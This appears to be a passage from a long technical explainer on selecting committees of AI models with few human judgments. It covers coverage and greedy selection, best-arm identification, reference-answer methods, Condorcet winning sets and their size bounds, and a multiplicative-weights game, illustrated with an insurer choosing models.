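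With larger committees, the adaptive method can also need more queries than full questioning. Suppose the tasks are so hard that the miss rate stays close to one, and that all candidates are within ε/k of the leader at every step. Ignoring logarithms, the adaptive method then needs k²/ε² queries per candidate at each step, or mk³/ε² for m candidates over k steps. Full questioning needs about mk/ε², where the k comes from ln N. The adaptive method therefore needs about k² times as many queries, which is nine times as many for a committee of three and a hundred times as many for a committee of ten.

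Greedy selection needs more tasks than full questioning for two reasons. It divides the tolerated error among k choices, so each comparison must be k times as accurate and needs k² times as many tasks. It also draws new tasks for every choice, which multiplies the total by another factor of k. Full questioning uses one sample for everything and needs only about k times as many tasks, because of the number of committees it has to compare.

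An insurer that doesn't know which case it is in can cap the adaptive method at mT queries, the number full questioning needs, and switch to full questioning if the method hasn't finished by then. This takes at most twice as many queries as full questioning alone in the bad case, and still saves queries in the good one.

The greedy method in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, designed for platforms where people vote on one another's statements, also takes a new sample for each choice. It asks about every remaining candidate even when the committee already satisfies the voter, so earlier choices don't save any questions. Its advantage is that no voter has to judge the whole pool, because it splits the candidates into batches and shows each batch to different voters. Every batch includes the current committee so that the method can calculate marginal gains.

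### Finding the best of several slot machines

Once the committee is fixed, choosing the next member is an example of *best-arm identification*. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out and wants to find the best one in as few pulls as possible, regardless of how much money the search wins or loses. Here each candidate is a machine, each task the committee misses is a chance to pull it, and the rescue rate is its chance of paying out. Unlike the payout chances of ordinary slot machines, every remaining candidate's rate changes when a member is added, because the committee then misses different tasks.

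The link matters because it shows how much room there is for improvement within a single step. Neoh and colleagues prove that, for any method, there are cases in which the expected number of questions is at least of order

Σ ln(1/δ) / (gap in rescue rate)²,

where the sum covers every candidate that trails the best by more than η. To see why, imagine that the best candidate solves half the missed tasks and another solves 40%. In a second version of the world, everything is the same except that the other candidate solves 60%. A reliable method must reject this candidate in the first world and choose it in the second. Only questions about this candidate can tell the two worlds apart, and it takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/0.1² of them. The same holds for each of the other candidates with its own gap, so the costs add up.

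The elimination routine matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, so no other routine can be much better at making a single greedy choice in every case. This result does not extend to choosing the whole committee. Full questioning can beat the adaptive method by a factor of k², so a method that reuses its tasks from one choice to the next might well improve on both.

### When one reference answer serves every candidate

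All these counts assume that every judgment of every candidate costs the same. This holds for an insurer whose handlers must read each summary to tell whether it is sound. It roughly holds when running the candidate is the main expense, as with the coding agents that Srinivasan and Menzies studied, where each repair attempt cost several dollars.

If a program can compare every candidate's answer with a correct one, a person only has to write down the correct answer once per task, which takes T reference answers instead of mT judgments. For example, if the insurer only cares about the payout figure, a handler can look up the right amount for each claim, and software can check all forty summaries against it. For the pool of 89, 11,700 reference answers replace the 1.04 million judgments. Adding candidates then takes little extra human work, since doubling the pool to 178 raises the number of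 reference answers to only about 13,400. The experiment with these 89 candidates used this method, with a program comparing their answers with lists of correct ones.

Under this cost model, the advantage of asking only about missed tasks largely disappears. Checking whether the committee fails on a task requires the reference answer, so the tasks it solves take as much human work as those it misses. Resolving the near tie described above would take 276,000 reference answers for one choice, while full questioning with greedy selection takes 7,800 for all three. Once a reference answer exists, there is little reason not to score every candidate against it, unless running the candidates is expensive.

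We then need to decide which tasks should get a reference answer. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Select-LLM, for deciding this when the goal is to choose a single best model. Every model first answers every task in a pool. Select-LLM starts by giving each model the same probability of being the best, then repeats three steps until the budget runs out.

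1. It picks the task on which the likely winners' answers differ most. Formally, this is the task with the lowest value of Σ pⱼpₖ s(j, k), where pⱼ is the current probability that model j is the best, s(j, k) is the similarity between the answers of models j and k, and the sum covers all pairs of models.
2. A person supplies the reference answer for this task, and a program scores every model against it.
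3. The method raises the probabilities of models that scored well and lowers the others.

If the insurer's two leading candidates give the same payout figure for a claim, looking up the true figure can't show which of them is better. Select-LLM therefore skips such claims and has the handlers check claims where the two candidates disagree.

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with 156 models in total, using existing outputs and scores. They drew 1,000 random pools from each dataset and counted how many reference answers each method needed to find the best model in every pool. Select-LLM needed fewer than the strongest of five alternatives on every dataset, ranging from 14.9% fewer on Russian–English translation to 81.8% fewer on one set of news summaries.

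Stopping earlier is riskier than these figures suggest. At the budget where Select-LLM found the best model 70% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model it chose scored at least 14.4% below the best in the worst 5% of trials. The corresponding loss at that budget was between 2.0% and 2.6% for all five alternatives, one of which picked tasks at random. Across all datasets and budgets, Select-LLM had the smallest such loss in 64 of 92 comparisons. But a user can't observe how often Select-LLM would be right, and it lacks a stopping rule and a theoretical guarantee, both of which the elimination routine has.

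*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) deals with tasks that arrive one at a time, so the organisation must decide immediately whether to pay for a reference answer. Its method, Online LLM Picker, makes this decision at random, with a probability based on the product of two quantities. The first is how much the models disagree on the task. Since the correct answer is unknown, the method treats each model's answer in turn as correct, calculates how much the models' scores would vary, and takes the largest result. The second is the remaining uncertainty about which model is best. A minimum probability keeps the method from skipping too many tasks once that uncertainty is low, but the method never requests a reference answer when all the models give the same answer.

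Favoring tasks that cause disagreement would distort the results, because those tasks aren't typical. To correct for this, the method divides each loss by the probability of requesting a reference answer for that task. If a task had a one-in-ten chance of getting a reference answer and got one, its loss counts ten times, to account for nine similar tasks that the method skipped.

Turrin and colleagues report that, across ten datasets and more than 130 models, the method needed up to 71.67% fewer reference answers than the best alternative. As tasks arrived, they also used the model it currently ranked best to answer those without reference answers. The total loss compared with using the best model throughout was up to 2.51 times smaller than with the best alternative. The savings in reference answers depend on how close the chosen model must come to the best model's score. To come within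 0.1%, the method saved between 21% and 71% on nine datasets and almost nothing on the tenth, a grammar-correction dataset. To come within 2.5%, it saved nothing on three datasets and needed 20% and 28% more reference answers on two others.

Neither method chooses a committee, and running it several times would not be enough to make it do so. As evidence builds up, both focus on the models most likely to be the best individually, so tasks that only a weak model solves have less and less influence on which judgments they collect. But in the ten-task example, the best pair included candidate C, which had the lowest accuracy of all. A method for choosing committees would have to search for tasks that the current members miss and another candidate might solve, and it would have to do so before anyone had written the reference answers.

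### Questions that sort several candidates at once

*Query-Based Committee Selection* (Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2026) does cover choosing committees, and it counts harder questions as more effort. It assumes a fixed election in which each voter on a known list has a complete ranking of the candidates, hidden from the method. Each question asks one voter to sort a set of candidates into ordered groups of stated sizes. For example, the voter may have to pick the single favourite among 100 candidates, or the better half. The aim is to elect nearly the same committee as the full rankings would, within a fixed limit on total effort.

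The simulations covered 5,000 elections for each of two ways of generating preferences, with 100 voters, 100 candidates and 50 seats in each election. Repeatedly asking voters to split groups in half worked best. With random rankings, this strategy recovered exactly the right committee using about 130,000 units of effort, while the worst strategies needed around ten times as much.

That result depends heavily on how the researchers measured effort. Under one of their two measures, splitting 100 candidates into halves takes 200 units of effort and naming the favourite takes 152. Under the other, both questions take the same effort. Most people would find naming a favourite far easier than halving the list, and a measure that reflected this would make halving look much less efficient. Zimet and colleagues discuss a simpler measure, the number of candidates a voter has to pick out, which is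 50 for halving and 1 for naming a favourite, but they did not use it in the simulations.

They also target the *k-Borda* rule rather than coverage. Under this rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, and the k candidates with the most points win. Because this takes the top k from a leaderboard, it can elect several candidates that are good at the same things. Zimet and colleagues leave the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which corresponds to coverage, to future work.

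One of their findings may also apply to choosing models. When voters had similar preferences, it was better to question a few of them thoroughly, and when preferences differed widely, it was better to ask every voter a few rough questions. If tasks take the place of voters, an insurer for which the same models do best on every claim would learn most by comparing the models closely on a few claims. An insurer for which the best models vary widely from claim to claim would do better to spread the same number of judgments over many more claims.

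## What it means for a set of models to win pairwise comparisons

Some work has no pass/fail test. Suppose the insurer also wants three models to draft letters to claimants, and its managers can say only which of two drafts they would rather send. With yes/no answers, a committee with the highest coverage scores at least one half against any other committee of its size. There may be no committee that does this when the feedback is pairwise, because majority preferences can form a cycle.

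### Majorities that form a circle

Suppose three kinds of letter are equally common, and the managers would rank three models on them like this:

| Kind of letter | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence | A | B | C |
| Payment | B | C | A |
| Refusal | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three kinds, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Whichever model the insurer chooses, another writes the better letter two thirds of the time. Each row ranks the models consistently, and the cycle appears only when the insurer counts wins across rows.

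This is Condorcet's paradox, which Nicolas de Condorcet described around the time of the French Revolution. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Six voters rank six candidates in the same circular order, each starting from a different candidate. Every candidate then loses to the one before it in the circle on five of the six ballots. Adding equal numbers of voters and candidates can bring this share as close to 100% as desired.

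Choosing several models doesn't solve the problem if the committee has to beat other committees. Neoh and colleagues show this with N candidates in a circle and N equally common tasks. The ranking on task 1 is 1, 2, ..., N. On task 2 it is 2, 3, ..., N, 1, and so on around the circle. For any committee S of k candidates, let T be the committee of the candidates immediately before them in the circle. On a task whose top candidate is not in S, the candidate ranked just above S's best member belongs to T, so T wins. S can avoid losing only on the k tasks whose top candidate it contains, so its win rate against T is at most k/N.

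With forty candidates, for example, the committee of candidates 1, 14 and 27 loses to the committee of 40, 13 and 26 on 37 of the 40 tasks. The second committee loses by the same margin to 39, 12 and 25, and every committee of three loses to some other committee by that margin.

In practice the insurer would lose less than these numbers imply. On each of the 37 tasks, the winning committee's best letter ranks exactly one place above the losing committee's best letter, and pairwise comparisons don't measure how much better one letter is than another. But the example shows that "beats every other committee of its size" is too strict a requirement, because there may be no committee that comes close to meeting it.

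### Comparing a committee with one outsider at a time

A weaker demand is that the committee do well against each single candidate left out of it. Elkind, Lang and Saffidine introduced this idea to voting theory in 2011, in *Choosing Collectively Optimal Sets of Alternatives Based on the Condorcet Criterion*, and Neoh and colleagues apply it to models. The committee's best member on each task represents it, and the *rival* is one fixed outside candidate. The committee's *winning value* is its win rate against its strongest rival:

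θ(S) = the smallest value, over all candidates x outside S, of the probability that some member of S ranks above x.

Here is a small example with four models and three kinds of letter:

| Share of letters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | E | H | F | G |
| 35% | F | H | G | E |
| 25% | G | H | E | F |

θ for the committee of E and F depends on the outsider that most often ranks above both members. G and H each rank above both only on the last kind of letter, which is 25% of the total. The strongest outsider therefore wins 25% of the time, and θ is 0.75.

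If the insurer could choose only one model, it should take H. H's strongest rival, E, beats it on 40% of letters, so H has a winning value θ of 0.6, while E has 0.4, F has 0.35 and G has 0.25. For a single winner, choosing the highest θ is the same as the established voting rule maximin. But the best pair doesn't include H. E and H together reach only 0.65, because F beats both on 35% of letters. H is a good second choice for every letter, but a second choice is less useful in a committee of specialists.

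An organisation can also use θ to work out how often adding one more model would help. A new member improves the committee's best output on exactly those tasks where it ranks above every current member, so 1 − θ is the largest share of tasks that any single addition would improve. For E and F this share is 25%, and adding either G or H would achieve it.

In the circle of forty, the committee of 1, 14 and 27 does much better against individuals than against other trios. Its strongest individual rival is candidate 40, which ranks above all three members on the 13 tasks that start anywhere from 28 to 40. The committee wins on the other 27 tasks, so θ is 0.675.

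### What this guarantees against other committees

A high winning value does give some protection against a rival committee. If S has winning value θ, then for every committee S′ it does at least as well on a share of tasks of at least

1 − |S′| × (1 − θ),

where |S′| is the number of members in S′. The proof takes two steps. S does worse than S′ on a task only if some member of S′ ranks above every member of S. Each member of S′ manages this on at most a share 1 − θ of tasks, so all of them together manage it on at most |S′| times that share.

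With θ = 0.9, the insurer's trio is guaranteed to do at least as well as any other trio on at least 70% of letters. The guarantee drops to 25% at θ = 0.75 and disappears at two thirds. In general, the bound guarantees nothing when θ is at most 1 − 1/|S′|. The circle of forty shows that the true share can also be low. There, the bound guarantees that the trio does at least as well as any other trio on 2.5% of tasks, and the true figure against the shifted trio is 7.5%.

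A committee can have a winning value of 0.9 and still never produce the best output. If ten models outside the committee each beat it on a different tenth of the tasks, each wins only 10% of the time, but one of them always beats the committee. Adding one model would then help little, even though replacing the whole committee might help a lot.

The guarantee is stronger when the two committees overlap. A shared member can't rank above a committee it belongs to, so only the members of S′ outside S count. If the insurer considers replacing one of its three models, the current three do at least as well as the new set on a share θ of letters.

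### How few members can secure a majority

A committee with θ above one half beats every outsider on a majority of tasks. Elkind, Lang and Saffidine called such a committee a *Condorcet winning set* and asked how many members are needed to guarantee that one exists for any rankings. Some papers define it to also allow an outsider to win exactly half of the tasks.

The committee size needed has an upper limit that grows slowly with the number of candidates. In any pool, some candidate beats at least half of the others by a majority. That candidate joins the committee, every candidate it beats is removed, and the process repeats with the rest. Each round at least halves the pool, so about log₂ m members are enough for m candidates. That means at most six members for the insurer's forty candidates and at most twenty for a million.

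They also showed that two members can be too few, by nesting one cycle of rankings inside another. In an example with this structure, there are three families, A, B and C, of five models each. On each task, the families rank in one of three cyclic orders (ABC, BCA or CAB), and the models within every family rank in the same one of five cyclic orders. If all fifteen combinations are equally common, any committee of two loses to some outsider on a majority of tasks.

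- If both members come from the same family, any model from the family before it in the circle ranks above both on two of the three family orders, or ten tasks out of fifteen.
- If they come from different families, one of those families comes directly after the family with no member. Call its member s, and take the model just before s in the family's own circle. This model beats s on four of the five internal orders. Its family ranks above the other member's on two of the three family orders. It therefore beats both members on eight tasks out of fifteen.

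Larger versions of this construction produce pools in which every committee of k models loses to some outsider on a share of tasks as close to 2/(k + 1) as desired. For k = 3, this share is one half. Three members might therefore always be enough to win a majority of tasks against every outsider, but in the worst pools no three members can win much more than half.

For almost a decade nobody knew whether any fixed number of members was enough for every pool. Jiang, Munagala and Wang settled this in 2020. Their work implies that every pool has a committee of k members that no outsider beats on more than 16/k of tasks, so with 32 members no outsider wins on a majority of tasks. Their method draws the first k/2 members at random from a carefully balanced lottery and sets aside the quarter of tasks on which those members rank lowest. Among the remaining tasks, the ones on which any given outsider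 beats the committee make up less than 8/k of all tasks. The method then chooses k/4 members for the tasks it set aside, which adds less than 4/k, and so on. These shares add up to less than 16/k.

Charikar and colleagues brought the number down from 32 to six in 2024. Halving a committee of six repeatedly leaves too few members at each stage, so they draw all six at once and track more exactly how much each voter likes the result. In *A Few Good Choices*, Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025) then reached five by deriving the lottery from a market model in which every voter has a budget and faces personal prices for the candidates.

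Most of this improvement depends on letting a different member represent the committee on each task. The log₂ m committee meets a stricter condition, since for each outsider, a single member wins a majority of their comparisons. No fixed committee size can guarantee that. Song and colleagues report that even if the single member has to win only 49% of comparisons, the best known bound on committee size is 3,927.

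### Why five are enough

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a proof without the market. The proof starts with a lottery that assigns each candidate a probability. For each task, the candidates fill a line from 0 to 1 in order from worst to best, each taking up a block as wide as its probability. A candidate's *height* on the task is the point where its block starts, which is the chance that it beats a random draw from the lottery. For example, if four candidates have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, from worst to best, their blocks start at 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, and these are their heights.

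1. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. There is a lottery under which every candidate has a height above t on at most a share 1 − t of tasks.
2. Draw k candidates from this lottery. On any one task, each draw is like picking a random point on the line and taking the candidate whose block contains it. The point lies above t with probability 1 − t, and in that case the block ends above t. The chance that none of the k blocks ends above t is therefore at most t^k. Averaged over tasks, this happens on at most a share t^k of them, so at least one committee does that well.
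3. Suppose an outsider ranks above every member of this committee on some task. One possibility is that no member's block ends above t, which is true of at most a share t^k of tasks. Otherwise some member's block does end above t. The outsider's block starts at that point or higher, so its height is above t, which is true of at most a share 1 − t of tasks.
4. No outsider can therefore beat the committee on more than a share 1 − t + t^k of tasks. The best choice of t makes this equal to 1 − (k − 1)/k^(k/(k−1)).

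For five members, the best threshold is about 0.669, and the two shares are 0.331 and 0.134. They add up to 0.465, which is less than half. For three members, the best threshold is about 0.577, and the two shares add up to 0.615.

Step 1 is the difficult one. Under any lottery, a candidate drawn from that same lottery has a height of t or more at most a share 1 − t of the time, because its block starts no higher than the random point that selected it. This limits the average over candidates, weighted by their probabilities, but a particular candidate might reach t much more often. Giving that candidate more probability widens its block and changes the heights of the others, so another candidate may then reach t too often. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that an equilibrium exists, shows that some lottery puts all its probability on the candidates that reach t most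 often. Under that lottery, the highest frequency equals the average, so no candidate reaches t more than a share 1 − t of the time.

The table compares the formula with the worst pools constructed so far. Each figure is the share of tasks on which the best committee of that size loses to the strongest model outside it.

| Committee size k | In the worst known pools, nearly | In any pool, at most |
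|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 52.8% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 46.5% |
| 10 | 18.2% | 30.3% |

An insurer with three places can therefore always find a trio with a winning value of at least 0.385, but it has no proof that any trio reaches a majority. Using the older idea of choosing some members first, and then the rest for the voters the first members serve badly, gives a better bound of 4.91/k for committees of about sixty or more.

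Charikar and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that three are enough, but five was still the best general bound in September 2026. That month, Colinot and Newman (2026) showed in *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* that the question is equivalent to one about directed graphs. The research group Epoch AI includes the search for a counterexample to the conjecture in its collection of unsolved problems, under the title *Condorcet Winning Sets*, with a program that can check any proposed election.

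For pools of fewer than nine candidates, the answer is three. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) used a computer to find the worst possible rankings for each size of pool and committee. It shows that three members can always win a majority in these pools, and that no committee size does worse than the 2/(k + 1) in the table's middle column. Earlier searches had to fix the number of voters, and the largest had twelve. This one treats the electorate as a distribution over rankings, so its results hold for any number of voters, or for an unlimited stream of tasks. Larger pools are harder to check because the number of rankings grows so fast, from 40,320 with eight candidates to 3.6 million with ten. The paper also proves the 2/(k + 1) limit for committees that contain at least eight ninths of the pool, but for the insurer that would mean 36 models out of forty.

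Rankings with more structure can need fewer members. Suppose voters and candidates are points on a plane and every voter prefers nearer candidates. Three members are then enough if distance is measured along a street grid, according to earlier work that Charikar and colleagues cite. When rankings are random, two members are usually enough. *Winning in the Limit* (2026) cites a result by Elkind, Lang and Saffidine that, as more voters rank a fixed set of candidates at random, the probability that a winning pair exists approaches one. This is because a random voter ranks an outsider above both members of a pair only a third of the time. With a trio, that falls to a quarter, which gives the trio a winning value of about 0.75. The bound of 0.385 is for the worst possible pattern of conflicting rankings, and an insurer has no particular reason to expect that pattern in its own pool.

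A stricter standard requires many more members. If the managers might overlook the best of three drafts, the insurer would want the second-best member to beat outsiders too. Results from Song and colleagues show that nineteen members are always enough for two to rank above any given outsider on at least half of all tasks, and that more than four are sometimes needed. The insurer might do better to help its managers choose among drafts than to pay for so many models.

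### Why greedy selection can fail

Adding a member never lowers θ, because the committee's best output on each task stays the same or improves, and the new member is no longer a rival. But θ doesn't have diminishing returns, as a four-candidate example from Neoh and colleagues shows. The ranking is b, a, d, c on two thirds of tasks and c, a, d, b on the other third.

| Committee | Strongest rival | Winning value θ |
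|---|---|---|
| a | b, ahead on 2/3 of tasks | 1/3 |
| a, c | b, ahead on 2/3 of tasks | 1/3 |
| a, b | c, ahead on 1/3 of tasks | 2/3 |
| a, b, c | d, never ahead | 1 |

Adding c to the committee of a gains nothing, but adding it to the larger committee of a and b gains a third. This could never happen with coverage. It happens here because θ depends only on the strongest rival. While b is outside the committee, adding c makes no difference, because a already beats b on every task where c does. Once b has joined, c is the strongest rival, and adding it removes the last limit on θ.

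If the two rankings are equally common, greedy selection can stall. The committee containing only a has a winning value of one half. Adding b leaves c ahead on half the tasks, adding c leaves b ahead on the other half, and adding d changes nothing. All three gains are zero, although adding both b and c would raise θ to 1. The proof of the 63% guarantee for coverage relied on some single addition always closing at least 1/k of the gap to the best committee, and here none does.

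Greedy selection can also choose the wrong members without stalling. In the example with E, F, G and H, it picks H first, which scores 0.6, and then adds E, which raises the score to 0.65. It misses the pair of E and F, which scores 0.75.

### What a computer can do with complete rankings

Suppose the insurer already has complete rankings of its candidates on a set of stored letters. To fill three places, it can calculate θ for all 9,880 trios and choose the best. For larger committees, Neoh and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the best θ. Their method combines exhaustive search with the bounds on winning sets.

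Suppose the insurer will accept a θ up to 10% below the best. Neoh and colleagues use a 2024 bound from Charikar and colleagues, which guarantees that there is a committee of K models that no outside model beats on more than 9.8217/K of tasks. For K = 99, that fraction is less than 10%.

- If the insurer wants 99 members or more, the computer checks every committee of up to 99. At least one has a winning value of 0.9 or higher, and the insurer can fill the remaining places with any other candidates, since additions never lower θ.
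- If it wants fewer than 99, the computer checks every committee of the size it wants and finds the very best one.

In both cases the computer never has to check committees of more than 99 members, however large the pool is. For a fixed accuracy, the running time is therefore polynomial in the number of candidates. But an exponent of 99 makes the search infeasible in practice, since doubling a large pool multiplies the number of committees to check by more than 2⁹⁹. Tightening the accuracy from 10% to 1% raises the limit from 99 members to 983. The newer bound of 4.91/K would roughly halve these limits, but they would still be far too high. The result is useful mainly for showing what is possible in principle.

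A better method would keep the accuracy out of the exponent. Its running time might be the cube of the number of candidates multiplied by some factor, perhaps enormous, that depends only on the accuracy. With twice as many candidates, it would then take eight times as long at any accuracy. Neoh and colleagues prove that no such method exists if the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This widely used but unproven assumption is that it takes exponential time to distinguish the two kinds of logical formula in Feige's proof, those that can be fully satisfied and those that always leave a fixed fraction of clauses unsatisfied.

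The proof starts from the maximum coverage problem. Under the same assumption, it is hard to tell whether some κ (kappa) sets cover every element or every choice of κ sets misses at least a fixed fraction, even for an algorithm whose running time may grow arbitrarily fast with κ. Neoh and colleagues turn each such problem into rankings, with one candidate for each set and a few extra candidates. If some κ sets cover everything, some committee of κ + 1 candidates has a winning value of at least (κ + 3)/(κ + 4), which is 6/7 when κ is 3. Otherwise, every committee of that size falls short of this value by a margin that depends only on κ and the fixed fraction. A method of the better kind, run with an error smaller than that margin, would tell the two cases apart faster than the assumption allows.

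Even so, θ is easier to approximate than coverage, for which Feige's proof sets a limit of 63%. This is because every pool contains some large committee with a winning value close to 1, so searching among moderately large committees is enough to find a good one. Coverage has no such guarantee, since even a large committee can miss most tasks if each task has only one candidate that solves it.

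## Finding a winning set from a limited number of comparisons

With complete rankings, the insurer could easily find the trio with the highest winning value θ, the win rate against its strongest outside rival. But each comparison takes a manager's time, and a complete ranking requires many. Forty drafts of one letter have just over 2¹⁵⁹ possible orders. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so a full ranking can take 160 comparisons or more. Sorting m candidates takes on the order of m log m comparisons per task, while judging each candidate yes or no takes only m judgments.

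In the simplest method, the insurer sorts all the candidates on T random tasks, calculates every committee's θ on this sample, and picks the highest. Neoh and colleagues show that the chosen committee's θ is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

T ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2(m − k)N/δ),

where N is the number of possible committees. This is the formula for coverage with an extra factor of m − k, because the sample now has to estimate each committee's win rate against each of its m − k outside rivals. If all these estimates are within ε/2 of the truth, so is the lowest of them. For forty candidates, three places, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 13,200 letters and 2.1 million comparisons, five times as many queries as full questioning with yes/no answers. At two minutes per comparison, one manager would need about 36 years.

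In the worst case, any method needs on the order of m/ε² comparisons, even to choose a single winner. The proof by Neoh and colleagues again uses coins. On each task, every candidate tosses its own coin. Those with heads rank above those with tails, and the order within each group is random. All the coins are fair except one, which lands heads with probability ½ + 4ε. The candidate with that coin beats each other candidate with probability ½ + 2ε, so its θ is ½ + 2ε, while every other candidate's θ is at most ½ − 2ε. As before, nearly every candidate must be queried about 1/ε² times. Each comparison involves only two candidates, so the total is still of order m/ε².

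### Averaging over rivals

As with coverage, savings may be possible for an insurer whose pool is easier than the worst case. Greedy selection on missed tasks found those savings for coverage, but it doesn't work for θ because θ lacks diminishing returns. Neoh and colleagues therefore replace the strongest rival with an average over rivals.

The average needs a weight for each candidate in its role as a rival. The weights, together called λ (lambda), add up to 1. Now draw a task at random and a rival according to the weights. The committee *covers* this pair if some member does at least as well as the rival on that task. *Weighted ordinal coverage*, written Φ_λ(S), is the probability that committee S covers the pair:

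Φ_λ(S) = Σ λₓ gₓ(S),

where gₓ(S) is the share of tasks on which some member does at least as well as x. For an outsider, this is the committee's win rate against it. For a member it is 1, since every candidate does at least as well as itself.

For fixed weights, this value has diminishing returns because it is ordinary coverage with task–rival pairs in place of tasks. A candidate "solves" a pair if it does at least as well as the rival on that task. The earlier proof still applies, and so does the guarantee that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

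An average is never lower than its smallest term, so the weighted ordinal coverage Φ_λ(S) is at least θ(S) for any weights. The two are equal when all the weight is on the strongest outside rival, so θ is the minimum of weighted ordinal coverage over all possible weights. This doesn't imply that θ has diminishing returns, because the weights that produce the minimum change as the committee grows.

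A committee that does well under one set of weights can still be a bad choice. Suppose four models rank as follows on three kinds of letter:

| Share of letters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | D | A | B | C |
| 20% | B | C | A | D |
| 20% | A | C | B | D |

Suppose A, B and C each have a weight of 30% as rivals, and D has a weight of 10%. The committee of A and B always covers A and B, since they are members, and one of them always beats C. But D beats both members on 60% of letters, so θ is only 0.4. The committee's weighted ordinal coverage is still 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, the highest of any pair, because D has so little weight. The committee of A and D has a lower weighted ordinal coverage, 0.88, but a θ of 0.8.

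### Comparing candidates with one rival at a time

For fixed weights, Neoh and colleagues build the committee one member at a time. Each choice uses the following steps.

1. Draw a random task, and draw a rival according to the weights.
2. Test the current committee. If the rival is a member, the committee covers the pair and no comparison is necessary. Otherwise, compare the members with the rival one by one. If any member wins, discard the pair and return to step 1.
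3. If every member loses, keep the pair. Compare each remaining candidate with this rival only, and count a success for each one that wins. If the rival is itself a remaining candidate, it counts as a success without a comparison.
4. Drop candidates whose share of successes is clearly too low, using the elimination routine from the yes/no case, and return to step 1 until the routine picks a winner.

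The method never compares the candidates with one another, so a kept pair takes at most forty comparisons in the insurer's pool, compared with about 160 for a full ranking. These comparisons are enough because the gain from adding a candidate is again the miss rate times the rescue rate, where both rates now refer to pairs.

In the example, greedy selection first chooses A, which covers 82% of pairs. Of the 18% that A misses, 12 percentage points are pairs where the letter is of the second kind and the rival is B or C, and 6 are pairs where the letter is of the first kind and the rival is D. B does at least as well as the rival in all of the missed pairs with the second kind of letter and none with the first, so its rescue rate is two thirds. C and D each have a rescue rate of one third. The method therefore adds B, which raises coverage by 0.18 × ⅔ = 0.12. This is the right choice for these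 weights, even though adding D would have doubled θ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final committee's weighted ordinal coverage is at least 63% of the best possible for its size, minus ε. The bound on the number of comparisons between new candidates and rivals is the bound for yes/no feedback, with the miss rate replaced by the miss rate plus ε/k.

This bound again leaves out the comparisons needed to find failures. Each failed pair takes 1/(miss rate) draws on average, and each draw can take as many comparisons as the committee has members. The method also has to estimate the miss rate before each choice, because the miss rate determines how accurately the elimination routine must measure rescue rates. In the version with the formal guarantee, this estimate uses about 2.5 million pairs per choice for three members, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence. The empty committee needs no testing,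 but testing a committee of one takes up to 2.5 million comparisons, which is already more than sorting all forty candidates on 13,200 letters. In their experiments, Neoh and colleagues used 200 pairs for this estimate. The method is only practical with a sample of roughly that size, but it then loses the formal guarantee.

### Auditing a short list

Whatever the weights were, the insurer can check the resulting committee directly. To *audit* a trio, it draws random letters and does two things with each. Two comparisons find the trio's best draft, and 37 more compare that draft with every outsider's. The lowest of the 37 win rates is the estimate of θ. Each letter takes m − 1 comparisons, 39 in this case, and the number of letters required for an error of at most ε is

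T ≥ ln(2(m − k)/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to 1,460 letters and about 57,000 comparisons. That would take one manager about a year, much less than 36 years but still a lot for checking one committee. Neoh and colleagues prove that the dependence on m and ε is unavoidable here too, since any outsider might be the one that beats the committee.

The insurer can often use fewer comparisons by dropping outsiders during the audit. Only the strongest outsider determines θ, so the insurer can stop comparing an outsider once its win rate against the committee is clearly lower than another's. The number of comparisons with an outsider is then roughly proportional to 1/max(gap, ε)², where the gap is the difference between the committee's win rate against that outsider and θ. With ε = 0.05, an outsider with a gap of 0.3 needs about 1/36 as many comparisons as one that is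 nearly tied for strongest.

Audits can also choose among several committees, which may come from any source, such as greedy selection under different weights, a leaderboard, or a manager's hunch. Suppose the insurer has ten proposed trios and wants one whose θ is within 0.05 of the best on the list. It now needs every estimate to be within 0.025, which takes four times as many letters before allowing for the larger number of estimates. The total is about 7,700 letters. Sorting all the candidates on each takes 1.2 million comparisons. (For four trios or fewer, auditing them separately on the same letters is cheaper than sorting.)

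Cutting the list from 9,880 trios to ten therefore saves only about 40% of the comparisons, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of trios. An adaptive version can save more by dropping trios that are clearly worse than the leader. But no audit can find a good trio that isn't on the list, so the guarantee is only relative to the best one listed.

### A game against the strongest rivals

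The other way to get from weighted ordinal coverage back to θ is to keep changing the weights. In the example, D kept beating the committee, which showed that its 10% weight was too low. Neoh and colleagues turn this into a repeated game in which one player picks committees and the other picks weights for the rivals.

1. Give all rivals equal weight.
2. Use greedy selection to find a committee for the current weights.
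3. Audit this committee against every outsider.
4. Multiply each rival's weight by e^(ηb), where b is the share of tasks on which it beat the committee and η is a fixed step size. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for R rounds, and keep all R committees.

The updating rule in step 4 is called *multiplicative weights*. If we start from the weights in the example and set η = 1, D's weight rises from 10% to 17% after it beats the committee of A and B on 60% of letters. A and B are still the best pair for the new weights, so D beats them again and its weight rises to 27%. Pairs that include D then become the best choice.

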